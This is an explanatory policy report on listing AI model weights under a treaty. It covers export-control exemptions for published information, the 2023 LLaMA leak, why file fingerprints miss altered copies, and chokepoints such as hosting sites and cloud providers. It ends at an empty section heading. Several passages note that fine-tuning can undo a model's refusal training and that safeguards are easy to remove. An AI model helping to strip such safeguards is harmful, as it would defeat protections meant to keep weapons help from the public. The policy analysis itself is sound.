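# Published and open-weight AI models under a treaty list of controlled weights

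## Model weights, control lists and the question of timing

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, so some governments have considered controlling weights the way they control nerve agents or missile parts. The United States briefly put some on its export list in 2025. A treaty on AI could go further and list weights that nobody may make, hold or hand over without permission. No treaty in force has such a list. One obstacle is that many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies.

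### What weights are

Developers begin an AI model by writing its architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, as computer code. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls on commercial goods, describes the outputs of an untrained model as largely meaningless. To train the model, developers feed it large amounts of data, and an algorithm scores its outputs and adjusts the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. Those numbers are the weights, and some models have a trillion of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a neural network, the kind of model behind most leading AI systems, a weight is the strength of one connection between two nodes.

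A model's architecture is often public or easy enough to reconstruct. The weights are the expensive part, and someone who has everything else has very little without them. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

Regulators usually measure a training run by the number of calculations that went into it, called training operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted every calculation spent on adjusting the weights, including in later rounds of training, but not the collection and cleaning of data. For a fixed architecture, more operations generally mean a better model, so the count serves as a rough stand-in for capability. It doesn't capture the improvement developers get by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.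 The Bureau conceded that developers with unpublished algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, and said it would consider better measures if any appeared.

Fine-tuning matters for a control list because it cheaply produces new models from old ones. It is further training of a finished model to change its behaviour or skills. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that makes a model refuse to help with a weapon. It takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in a July 2024 report on open-weight models.

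Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, fine-tuned smaller models on worked answers from its R1 model. Distillation complicates the use of a control list because it requires the stronger model's answers but not its weights. Another developer can therefore gain some of the model's ability through an ordinary paid interface without obtaining the listed file.

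### Closed and open weights

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells access through a website or a programming interface that other software can call. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. Most such models are not fully open source, because the developer holds back the training data and code. Bengio and colleagues rank models by how open they are, from those no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and finally to weights, code and data that anyone may use without restriction.

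The most important rung of that ladder for a control list is the one where the file itself leaves the developer's control. Here, "release" means making weights available for public download. Bengio and colleagues use "model release" more loosely to include access through an interface, but the two situations call for different rules. A company that sells access can watch for abuse, block a customer, repair a fault for all users at once or switch the model off. After release, it can do none of this for the copies that other people run. NTIA observes that users can then alter the model beyond what the developer planned and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use.

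Developers have decent reasons to release model weights. With open weights, outside researchers can check a company's claims about its model, a clinic can keep patient records on its own premises, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model that no large company would adapt for them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes these benefits over several pages before it turns to the risks. A list that blocked releases would take away some of these benefits, so its defenders have to show that it does enough good to justify the loss.

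### What a control list does

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the obvious model for such a treaty. The official text, *Chemical Weapons Convention* from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), prohibits the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires their destruction. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* contains three lists, called schedules, which identify the chemicals subject to inspection and reporting rules but do not define what a chemical weapon is. A poison that appears on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if someone means to use it as one, because the general ban depends on purpose.

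The schedules classify chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary use they have. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and either a history as weapons or properties that suit them to be weapons. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a risk but that industry may make in bulk. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses mustard gas as an example: sulfur mustard is on Schedule 1, its precursor thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, and thionyl chloride is on Schedule 3.

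The duties get lighter down the scale:

- **Schedule 1.** States may make, hold, use or transfer these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The treaty wording reproduced in NACWC's *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000*, from India's national authority for the convention, caps the total for those purposes at one tonne at any given time. A member may send them only to another member, and WTO's *International export regulations and controls* adds that the recipient may not pass them on to a third state.
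- **Schedule 2.** Plants that produce, process or consume these chemicals file declarations, under the rules in NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*.
- **Schedule 3.** A British site must declare in advance if it will make more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical in a year, according to UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), the guidance from the UK's national authority.

Some entries cover whole families of chemicals built on a common structure, so a producer cannot escape the list by swapping one small group of atoms for another. This also lets a fairly short document cover many substances. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that member states had declared by the end of 2023.

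Export-control lists that states coordinate are a different instrument from a treaty list, although people often mention the two together. The best-known example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on a common list of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement has no inspectors and is not legally binding. Each government writes the list into its own regulations and makes its own licensing decisions. The controls apply mainly to exports. A company may build and keep a listed machine at home, but it needs a licence to ship it to a foreign buyer.

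The 2025 American rule, which Washington has since rescinded, put model weights on an export list. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. American companies did not need permission to train such a model or store it in the United States. The rule did not cover weights that a developer had already published, in line with the usual exemption for information in the public domain.

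If a treaty instead treated the strongest weights like Schedule 1 chemicals, training or keeping a model with such weights would require a permitted purpose. Releasing the weights would transfer them to every country, including non-members, with no way to stop anyone passing them on. That would violate any rule that listed items may go only to other members. A treaty list copied from Schedule 1 would therefore in effect ban the release of whatever it named, whether or not the drafters intended that.

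### Why a file is harder to list than a chemical

Chemical controls are based on quantity, as with the one-tonne ceiling and the 30-tonne threshold. A research laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year has nothing to declare. These limits rest on the assumptions that a small amount is less dangerous than a large one and that an inspector can tell the difference. Chemicals can also be used up or destroyed. A mustard shell works only once, and a state can reduce its stock by burning it in front of inspectors.

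None of this applies to weights. Running a model does not change its weights. A single copy gives its holder all of the model's capabilities, and making another requires only storage space. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. If a government deletes its copy while inspectors watch, they can confirm that this copy is gone but not whether others exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same reasoning to exports. Because one diversion could make the weights permanently available to anyone, officials were to start from a presumption of refusal for every destination outside a small group of trusted partners.

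A listed model is also harder to identify than a listed chemical. A laboratory can recognise thiodiglycol because it is always the same molecule, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A model made by altering released weights or combining them with others may share few exact values with the listed original and still do everything the original did. Chemical lists can cover whole families because related molecules share a skeleton that can be written down, but the equivalent for models is less reliable. Developers can plant identifying patterns in their weights, but Bengio and colleagues describe making these patterns survive modification as an open problem, and researchers are still working on ways to infer whether one model descends from another.

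Before release, though, the comparison with chemicals looks much better. Producing the first copy of a frontier model takes a large data centre and a great deal of money, neither of which is easy to hide. The developer then keeps the few copies of the weights on servers it controls, so a government knows whom to contact. Theft could end that control. Bengio and colleagues doubt that current security would stop the best-resourced attackers, although they knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

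A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the whole subject. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, say that open-weight models come with "no undo button". For example, the French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server to switch off.

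### Three questions about timing

NTIA concluded that any restriction on the availability of weights will be most effective on models that developers have not yet widely released. That wording allows for some effect after release. The largest models still need powerful hardware to run, and a state can still punish particular uses of a model it failed to contain. It is less clear whether these remaining controls justify an entry in a treaty.

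Listing a model achieves little if anyone can already download another with the same dangerous capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this reasoning when it left models below 10^26 operations uncontrolled, because their weights were already on machines around the world and foreign suppliers offered similar models. Released models thus set a capability floor below which controls achieve little, and every stronger release raises it. The floor may be high, since advanced open-weight models tend to trail the closed frontier by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If a list takes years to negotiate, models equal to those it names could be free to download by the time it takes effect.

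A possible alternative to a list is pre-release review, in which officials assess a model before its developer publishes the weights, with or without the power to stop publication. Reviewers could examine the model itself instead of guessing its capabilities from the number of training operations, and they could do so while it is still possible to keep the weights from spreading. But NTIA notes that most research on the capabilities of open-weight models uses ones already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. Reviewers would also have to judge what other people could turn the model into after removing its safeguards.

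One common proposal is to judge each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can compound, so every release in a series might pass the test while the total risk rises substantially. A fixed list would at least set a standard that did not change with each approval. A review also needs a rule about which models it must cover, most likely a threshold of capability or training operations, and such a rule would make up much of a control list.

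## How export-control regimes exempt published information

Governments writing a treaty list of controlled weights would probably start from their existing export-control lists. All the main lists exempt information that is already public, in a few lines that hardly vary from one list to the next. The exemption has some strange results for weights. For instance, an American company could need a licence to send a controlled file to one foreign customer but not to post the same file for the whole world.

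### The wording in each regime

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) opens with general notes that apply across its categories. The General Technology Note exempts technology that is "in the public domain", basic scientific research, and the minimum information required for a patent application. The General Software Note exempts public-domain software and retail software that anyone can buy and install without much help from the supplier.

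The EU's dual-use regulation, number 2021/821, makes the Wassenaar list and several others binding on exporters in the member states. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which replaced the control list annexed to that regulation, defines "public domain" as technology or software "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright restrictions do not take an item out of the public domain under this definition, although the term usually means that no copyright applies. An engineering textbook on sale in any bookshop is therefore in the public domain for export purposes, even if copyright prevents others from reprinting it.

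The same eight words appear in almost every export-control regime. Derr's *Wassenaar* (1998), a message to a software mailing list, reproduces them from the Wassenaar text of the time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016), which 48 governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, apply to nuclear material, equipment and know-how, also contains them. So do the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022), which covers laboratory equipment that could help someone make biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), which covers rockets, drones and their parts.

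American regulators use the word "published" instead. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, a section of the US Export Administration Regulations, exempts unclassified technology and software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Its examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. The section has no price limit, but under an older version, information counted as published if it was free or cost no more than copying and distribution, according to COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of research universities.

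The regimes differ mainly in how they deal with published software:

| Regime | Published technology | Published software |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Exempt | Exempt |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Exempt | Same principles as for technology |
| Australia Group | Exempt | Exempt |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Exempt | Exempt only if general-purpose and mass-market |
| EU list, European Commission | Exempt | Exempt, except nuclear software |
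| US rules, eCFR | Exempt, except some gun-making files | Exempt, except some encryption software and gun-making files |

Under the missile regime's condition, posting a missile-guidance program online does not free it from control, however many people download it, because guidance programs are neither general-purpose nor mass-market. The EU's nuclear software note has no exemption for published software, but this may be a drafting accident. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tells governments to apply the same principles to software as to technology, which suggests that published nuclear software should be exempt from control.

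In the 2022 Wassenaar text, the exemption for public-domain software has no exception for encryption. The exception for cryptographic items applies only to retail software and to the code that comes with authorised exports. Commentators sometimes get this wrong, and New America's *Export Controls and Open Source Software* describes the Wassenaar exemption as not applying to cryptographic items. The United States is stricter than Wassenaar and controls published encryption software unless the source code meets separate criteria.

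These notes seldom change. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records no amendments to the general notes. A further EU update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a trade-software company, mentions new chipmaking equipment, materials and some information-security libraries, but not the exemption. The Wassenaar states issued a newer list in December 2025, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025). Rewriting the exemption for weights would be slow in at least one of these bodies, because any change to the nuclear guidelines needs unanimous consent.

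### Are weights technology or software?

Export lists divide what they control into goods, software and technology, and the exemption for published information covers only software and technology. HEECA's *When are items "decontrolled"?* (2022), guidance for British universities, states that publication never exempts a physical good from control. Whether the exemption can apply to model weights therefore depends first on which class they belong to.

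The EU list defines software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program as "a sequence of instructions". Weights contain no instructions. The program that runs a model is often short and public, and it reads the weights as data. The weights shape what the computer does far more than that program does, but this doesn't make them instructions, just as a photograph doesn't become a program when image-viewing software displays it.

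Technology is a better fit, though still an imperfect one. The EU list defines it as "specific information necessary for" the development, production or use of goods, in forms that include formulae, algorithms and tables recorded on a disk. A file of weights is an enormous table of numbers. But the general note controls only information required for another controlled item, and only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for that item's controlled performance. A controlled chip doesn't need any particular set of weights to work. A model that could guide a user through building a uranium centrifuge presumably holds the relevant information in its weights, but nobody could identify which portion of the weights contains it.

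A government that wants to control weights therefore has to write an entry for them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in its 2025 rule, which classed them as technology. Every regime in the table exempts published technology, apart from the American exception for gun-making files. If drafters classed weights as software instead, a specialised missile or nuclear model might stay under control after publication in some places. If they created a new class, the exemption would not cover weights unless they also extended the standard definition of "public domain", which mentions only technology and software. A treaty could keep or drop the exemption through its choice of category, without anyone debating it.

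### Does a free download count as publication?

Most open-weight models count as published information under these regimes. The American definition expressly includes posting on internet sites available to the public. The other regimes list no methods, but a file that anyone can download and share clearly meets the standard wording. Selling a model's answers through a website or programming interface does not count as publishing the model, because the public never receives the weights.

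Some developers require users to fill in a form before downloading the weights. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)*, a short compliance guide, describes public information as information on a website "with no access controls", which would exclude even a registration page. The regulation itself also accepts subscriptions available without restriction to any individual who wants the information. A form that everybody passes looks much like such a subscription, but one that lets staff turn applicants away does not. Meta approved researchers case by case when it offered its first LLaMA model in February 2023, so it had not published the weights in the export-control sense.

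### Do licence terms defeat the exemption?

Many open-weight models have licences that set conditions. Meta's later Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, and other licences forbid military use. These conditions do not affect the exemption, because they limit how people may use the file, while the export definitions concern only whether people may pass it on.

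It is harder to tell whether the exemption applies when a licence sets conditions on redistribution. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which sets a mild condition that anyone redistributing the weights must keep the copyright notice. The GNU General Public License sets stronger conditions, which free-software developers argued over in the 1990s. It lets anyone share a program, provided that they also share the source code and pass on the same freedoms. Derr objected that this was a restriction on further dissemination, so the exemption might not apply. The GNU Project's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* reaches the opposite conclusion from the sentence about copyright, but says that no lawyer had checked its reading.

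A licence that works through copyright is a copyright restriction, so the definition disregards it. That reading seems to me to fit the wording, and it goes further than the GNU Project needed.

  

A clause that banned redistribution outright would also leave the exemption intact, just as "all rights reserved" does for the textbook.

Copyright may not cover weights, because courts have yet to settle whether numbers produced by an algorithm have an author. Without copyright, a licence binds people only as a contract, and the sentence on copyright no longer applies. A ban on redistribution would then count as a restriction, and so would a clause excluding certain territories, such as the one in Tencent's Hunyuan licences that excludes the EU. The American section has no sentence on copyright, although its references to libraries and paid subscriptions make sense only if copyrighted works can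 qualify.

Taken literally, this would let a model stay under export control because of a clause that few people obey, even though anyone could download it. Drafters could avoid that result by basing the exemption on whether the public can actually obtain the file.

### Leaked and stolen weights

About a week after Meta began approving researchers for access to LLaMA, somebody put the weights on BitTorrent. No export-control entry covered them, but the leak shows a gap in the definitions of published information, which all require that someone has made the item available without specifying who.

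On a literal reading, a thief who posts a controlled file on a public website has published it. The thief is still guilty of theft and probably of an unlicensed export, but anyone who later downloads the file is handling public information. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* supports a narrower reading of the US commercial rules, under which information counts as published only if the person who released it was free to do so. A release by someone bound by a non-disclosure agreement, for instance, would not count. On this reading, leaked weights would stay controlled, and thousands of people who downloaded them could be breaking the law whenever they sent a copy abroad.

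The literal reading lets a criminal end a control by posting stolen weights, while the narrower reading leaves officials with a rule they cannot enforce against most of the people it binds. The narrower reading would still be of some use in a treaty, because it would keep large companies from building products on a stolen model. The American exemption covers only unclassified material, so it would not cover classified weights even if they leaked. Under either reading, weights that a foreign intelligence service steals and keeps secret remain controlled, because they have not been made available to the public.

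### Why regimes exempt published information

The most practical reason for the exemption is that published information is hard to control. Privacy International's *Open-source software* explains that governments choose dual-use items partly by their "ability to control effectively the export of the goods", and that open-source software is exempt because controlling it is so difficult. The same argument applies to weights once many people hold copies. It is weaker in the first hours after a release, when a few hosting sites may have most of the copies, and for models so large that few people can run them. More importantly, control is still feasible before release, so the argument supports exempting weights that are already public but not letting a developer publish them.

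American regulators do not always exempt information once it is published. They still control files posted online that can be loaded directly into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun. This exception is narrow, but it is the closest precedent for model weights in the export-control texts. People can use such a file, or run a model, without understanding how it works, whereas they have to understand a scientific paper to apply it.

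Exempting published information also protects open science, since scientists could hardly work with foreign colleagues if every result needed a licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) excludes the results of fundamental research from the commercial export rules if the researchers intend to publish them. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists catalogue courses and open patent applications among the other exclusions.

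Open weights serve science, but most of the strongest open-weight models are commercial products. The regimes define basic scientific research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". A university model released to study how training works would fit that definition far better than a company's coding assistant. The American rule also does not exempt controlled technology given to researchers for use in their work. Listed weights supplied to a laboratory would remain controlled, so a regime could allow supervised scientific access while still restricting release.

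Free speech is the hardest reason for the exemption to apply to model weights. American courts have treated some source code as speech, partly because programmers read it to exchange ideas, but nobody reads a trillion weights that way. A developer could answer that publishing weights communicates something to the researchers who study them with software, and that a government power to stop publication is dangerous whatever the format. The second argument holds whether or not weights are expressive, and it is relevant to any treaty that requires permission before release.

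### When publishing ends the control

Official American guidance once explained the central loophole, which was that publishing technology could itself exempt it from export controls. A question and answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) describes a scientist who plans to publish research in a foreign journal, in a field where exports need a licence to every country except Canada. The scientist needed no licence to send the paper to the publisher, because the rules did not cover technology already available to the public or technology "made public by the transaction in question".

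Under this rule, the developer of a listed model needs a licence to send the weights to one company in a restricted country. If the developer uploads them to a public website, where that company and anyone else can copy them, the upload itself makes them public and the control no longer applies. The University of Nevada, Reno likewise describes the commercial exclusion as covering technology and software that "will be published".

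The loophole has probably lasted because few people wanted to use it. A firm with a valuable process for making turbine blades has a strong reason to keep it secret, so governments could rely on commercial interest to prevent the widest disclosures and use licences for the narrower ones. Some AI companies, by contrast, spend large sums on a model and then give away the weights to attract users or weaken a competitor.

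British guidance is stricter about timing. According to HEECA, an intention to publish does not put controlled research in the public domain, and exporting it before publication may be an offence. A British researcher who emails a controlled draft to a co-author abroad therefore risks committing an offence, whereas the American definition of "published" covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors or editors with the intention of making it public.

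The exemption is less clear when the export and the publication are the same act. The EU regulation counts making technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export. The weights are not yet public at the moment of upload, so a strict official could require a licence, while a lenient one could treat export and publication as simultaneous and the weights as exempt. Even the strict approach would only expose the developer to punishment. Once the file had spread without restriction, it would qualify for the exemption, and later exporters would need no licence.

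The US arms regulations, known as ITAR, cover military items and related technical data. The University of Nevada, Reno explains that such data can become public only by the means the regulations list or with explicit authorisation from the State Department. The list includes unlimited distribution in any form, in nearly the same words as the commercial rules, but ITAR also requires the responsible agency to approve it first. The State Department has therefore held that anyone who wants to post controlled technical data online must get permission first, a position that publishers have fought in court.

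For weights, that condition matters more than the definition of "public domain". The commercial approach lets a developer decide whether its own model stays on the list, while the arms approach has a government decide when it can still keep the weights from spreading. But an American approval rule does not stop a developer in a country without one from releasing weights, and a government may approve releases that its neighbours consider dangerous.

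### Published recipes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention needs no public-domain exemption because its schedules list chemicals, not information, so a journal article describing how to make a scheduled chemical is not a scheduled item. The convention also commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful chemistry. But it forbids them to assist or encourage anyone "in any way" to make chemical weapons, so giving a recipe to someone who plans an attack could breach the treaty even if the recipe came from a library.

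Under the general note in the EU's export-control list, an unpublished process for producing a listed chemical can be controlled technology, but it stops being so once it is public. The chemical itself remains listed, which partly makes up for the exemption. Anyone who follows a published route still has to buy precursors, equip a laboratory and make the substance, and inspectors or customs officers can intervene at each step.

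Weights have no equivalent second stage at which somebody has to manufacture the dangerous item, because the published file is already the finished product.

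## What can still be controlled after weights are released

A government that lists a model after its release cannot get the file back, but it can still give orders to companies that store the file, rent out computers to run it, or sell products built on it. Those orders constrain law-abiding businesses much more than someone with a copy on a private disk, so a late listing does more to limit careless commercial use than to stop a terrorist group.

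### Why nobody can recall the file

Many developers release weights through Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models and data. Other sites soon offer the same weights, cloud companies store them for their customers, and private users save them to their own disks. The developer can delete its page, but the other copies remain. Nobody has a list of the copies, because anyone with the weights can duplicate them without telling the developer. If people share them over BitTorrent, one connected computer with a complete copy is enough to keep them available.

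Even very large models can spread quickly. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. At 4 bits per weight, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Downloading them takes a little over three hours at one gigabit per second, or about 31 hours on a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

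*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares released weights with the Chinese telecom equipment that Congress ordered removed from rural American networks. The approved costs of removal have reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. But technicians can at least find that equipment and take it down, which nobody can do with all the copies of a file.

Governments can also have little time to act before a release. Moonshot announced K3 and began selling access to it on 16 July 2026. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Within hours the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions, as Stout (2026) recounts in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Moonshot still released the weights on 27 July. After that, sanctions could still hurt the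 company, but they could not take K3 away from people who had downloaded it.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta had good reason to try to get its first LLaMA models back after they leaked, because it had offered them only to approved researchers. The leak began in early March 2023, when a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to all four versions, which had 7 to 65 billion weights and together took up a little over 200 gigabytes. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, with the stated aim of saving the company bandwidth.

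Meta responded with takedown requests. American copyright law protects a website from liability if it promptly removes material that a rights holder complains about, so large sites usually comply. GitHub took down a page with a script that downloaded the leaked weights. Meta also sent requests to Hugging Face, but converted copies of LLaMA stayed on that site for months. The torrent had no central server and kept running.

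By mid-March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on a MacBook, and Stanford researchers had fine-tuned that version to follow instructions for less than $600. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. After that, Meta had little reason to keep trying to remove copies of the older model.

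The requests removed some of the easiest download links and reminded companies that Meta had licensed LLaMA for research only. A firm with lawyers was unlikely to sell a product built on it. But anyone willing to take the legal risk could still get the weights. LLaMA was weak by current standards, so the failure to contain it probably did little harm, but a much stronger model would spread in the same way.

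### Why a list of file fingerprints fails

A treaty body could try to make hosting sites detect listed files automatically. It would publish a fingerprint of each file, a short code that a standard algorithm computes from the contents, and sites would check every upload against the list. One common algorithm, SHA-256, computes a 256-bit code for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, and two different files practically never share one. Online platforms already use similar lists to screen uploads for known images of child abuse.

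For weights, the method detects only exact copies. If someone changes a single bit of the file, about half the bits of the fingerprint change, and nobody can tell from the new fingerprint that the two files are related. People who use open-weight models often alter the files, usually for ordinary reasons. They round a model's weights so that it needs less memory. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible values for each weight and a 4-bit format has only 16, so nearly every stored number changes, yet the model often works almost as well. Fine-tuning also changes the numbers. Hobbyists merge two models of the same shape by averaging their weights. If a given weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in the other, it is 0.25 in the merged model, whose file matches neither original. Even converting a file to another format changes the fingerprint, though the weights stay the same.

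In April 2023, university researchers published Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. To respect Meta's licence, they published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Anyone who had LLaMA's weights could add the differences to them and get a working model. The published file would not have matched a fingerprint of either LLaMA or the finished Vicuna.

Inspectors could use looser comparisons that measure how similar two sets of weights are. These would catch many compressed or lightly fine-tuned copies, but someone would have to decide how much similarity counts as a match, and inspectors would need access to the suspect file. Such comparisons would also miss a distilled model, which contains none of the original's numbers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter from technology companies opposed to restrictions, concedes that modified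 versions of released weights are "difficult to trace or reverse".

Altering a model can also remove its safeguards, a risk that Özcan and colleagues say current governance is not equipped to handle. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites research from May 2026 that found safeguards quick and easy to remove. Reviewers can test before release how durable the safeguards are. After release, a hosting site that carries only the original version has no influence over altered ones.

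### Hosting sites, cloud companies and commercial users

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints, which are places that many users have to pass through and where a government can give orders. An open-weight model has no single chokepoint comparable to the developer of a closed-weight model. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its closed-weight Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

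Hosting sites are the first place to try. Adding a model to the list after its release could oblige Hugging Face, and Chinese equivalents such as Alibaba's ModelScope, to remove it and refuse new uploads under its name. Filtering by name is crude, but most people find models by name, so casual downloads would fall. Determined users could still use a torrent or a site in a country outside the treaty. A treaty body whose members must vote is unlikely to act in the first hours, while there are still few copies.

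Cloud companies matter more for the largest models, which few users can run on their own machines. Some of these companies run open-weight models themselves and sell access to them. They know which models they are running, and a government could order them to stop. Others rent out bare machines and know the customer's name, payment details and number of chips, but usually not what is on the disks. They could find listed weights only by searching their customers' data, which would breach the privacy that banks and hospitals pay for. A treaty could more easily require them to verify the identity of anyone who rents a large number of chips. This would help investigators trace a suspicious customer but would not show which model the customer had loaded.

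Companies that build products on open weights are the easiest to influence. Senator Cotton's office, in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, named Airbnb's chatbot, which runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and a coding agent from Cursor based on Kimi. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, adds the delivery company DoorDash. Large firms like these have auditors and would be foolish to run a prohibited model in secret to save money. Smaller users are harder to find. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. A company might not know that a supplier's software includes one.

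Governments can also refuse to buy. According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has enacted works through government purchasing, including a December 2025 order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a broader rule that would require any model to pass tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss-of-control risks before companies could offer it on the market. A government could apply that rule to a model whose weights were already public.

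None of this does much to stop someone who downloads a model to plan an attack. But controls on commercial use could reduce what a developer earns from releasing a model. Stout objects that open-weight models "generate no revenue stream to embargo". Downloads don't, but Moonshot also sells access to K3, and Sharma notes reports that its income from that business has tripled since the release. K3's licence also requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. If treaty members barred their companies from paying for listed models, some developers might withhold their next model's weights. This is probably the best reason to list a model that is already public, though it is weaker when a government supports the developer for strategic purposes, as the House Homeland Security Committee believes Beijing does.

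### The hardware needed to run a model

Running a large model quickly takes accelerators (chips designed for AI calculations) with enough total memory to hold all the weights. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, K3's weights alone take up 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill about ten H200s. A standard server has eight, so K3 would need a second server.

The number depends heavily on the storage format. Moonshot stored most of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at 4 bits per weight, so 4 bits is realistic for K3. A 16-bit version would need four times as much memory. The table also includes DeepSeek's R1 and two of the smaller models distilled from it.

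| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Size | 141-gigabyte accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 40 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 4 | 336 gigabytes | 3 |
| Large model distilled from R1 | 70 billion | 4 | 35 gigabytes | 1 |
| Small model distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 4 | 0.75 gigabytes | None needed |

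These figures are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text the model is working on. However, K3 consists largely of 896 separate parts, called experts, and uses only 16 at a time. This reduces the calculation but not the storage, because the next piece of text may need different experts. A user willing to accept much slower answers could therefore keep most of the experts in ordinary server memory.

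The need for such hardware keeps most individuals from running K3, at least at a useful speed, but it is no great obstacle to a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group. A large AI data centre has tens of thousands of accelerators, and a treaty could reasonably require governments to register sites of that size. Registering every group of ten accelerators would cover many ordinary businesses and laboratories. Users can also rent the chips for a day. According to Kratsios, Moonshot got around American chip controls by using Nvidia servers in Thailand. Stout calls the existing chip restrictions "expensive speed bumps" and thinks governments should look elsewhere for a control point.

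Smaller derived models weaken the hardware limit further. The 70-billion-weight model in the table can run on a well-equipped laptop, and the smallest fits on a phone. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. A small model loses much of the large one's general knowledge, but someone who wants a single dangerous skill could train a small model for that skill alone. Once somebody had shared a smaller version, the size of the original would offer little protection. Hardware controls are therefore most useful for the newest and largest models, and only until good small versions appear.

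### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

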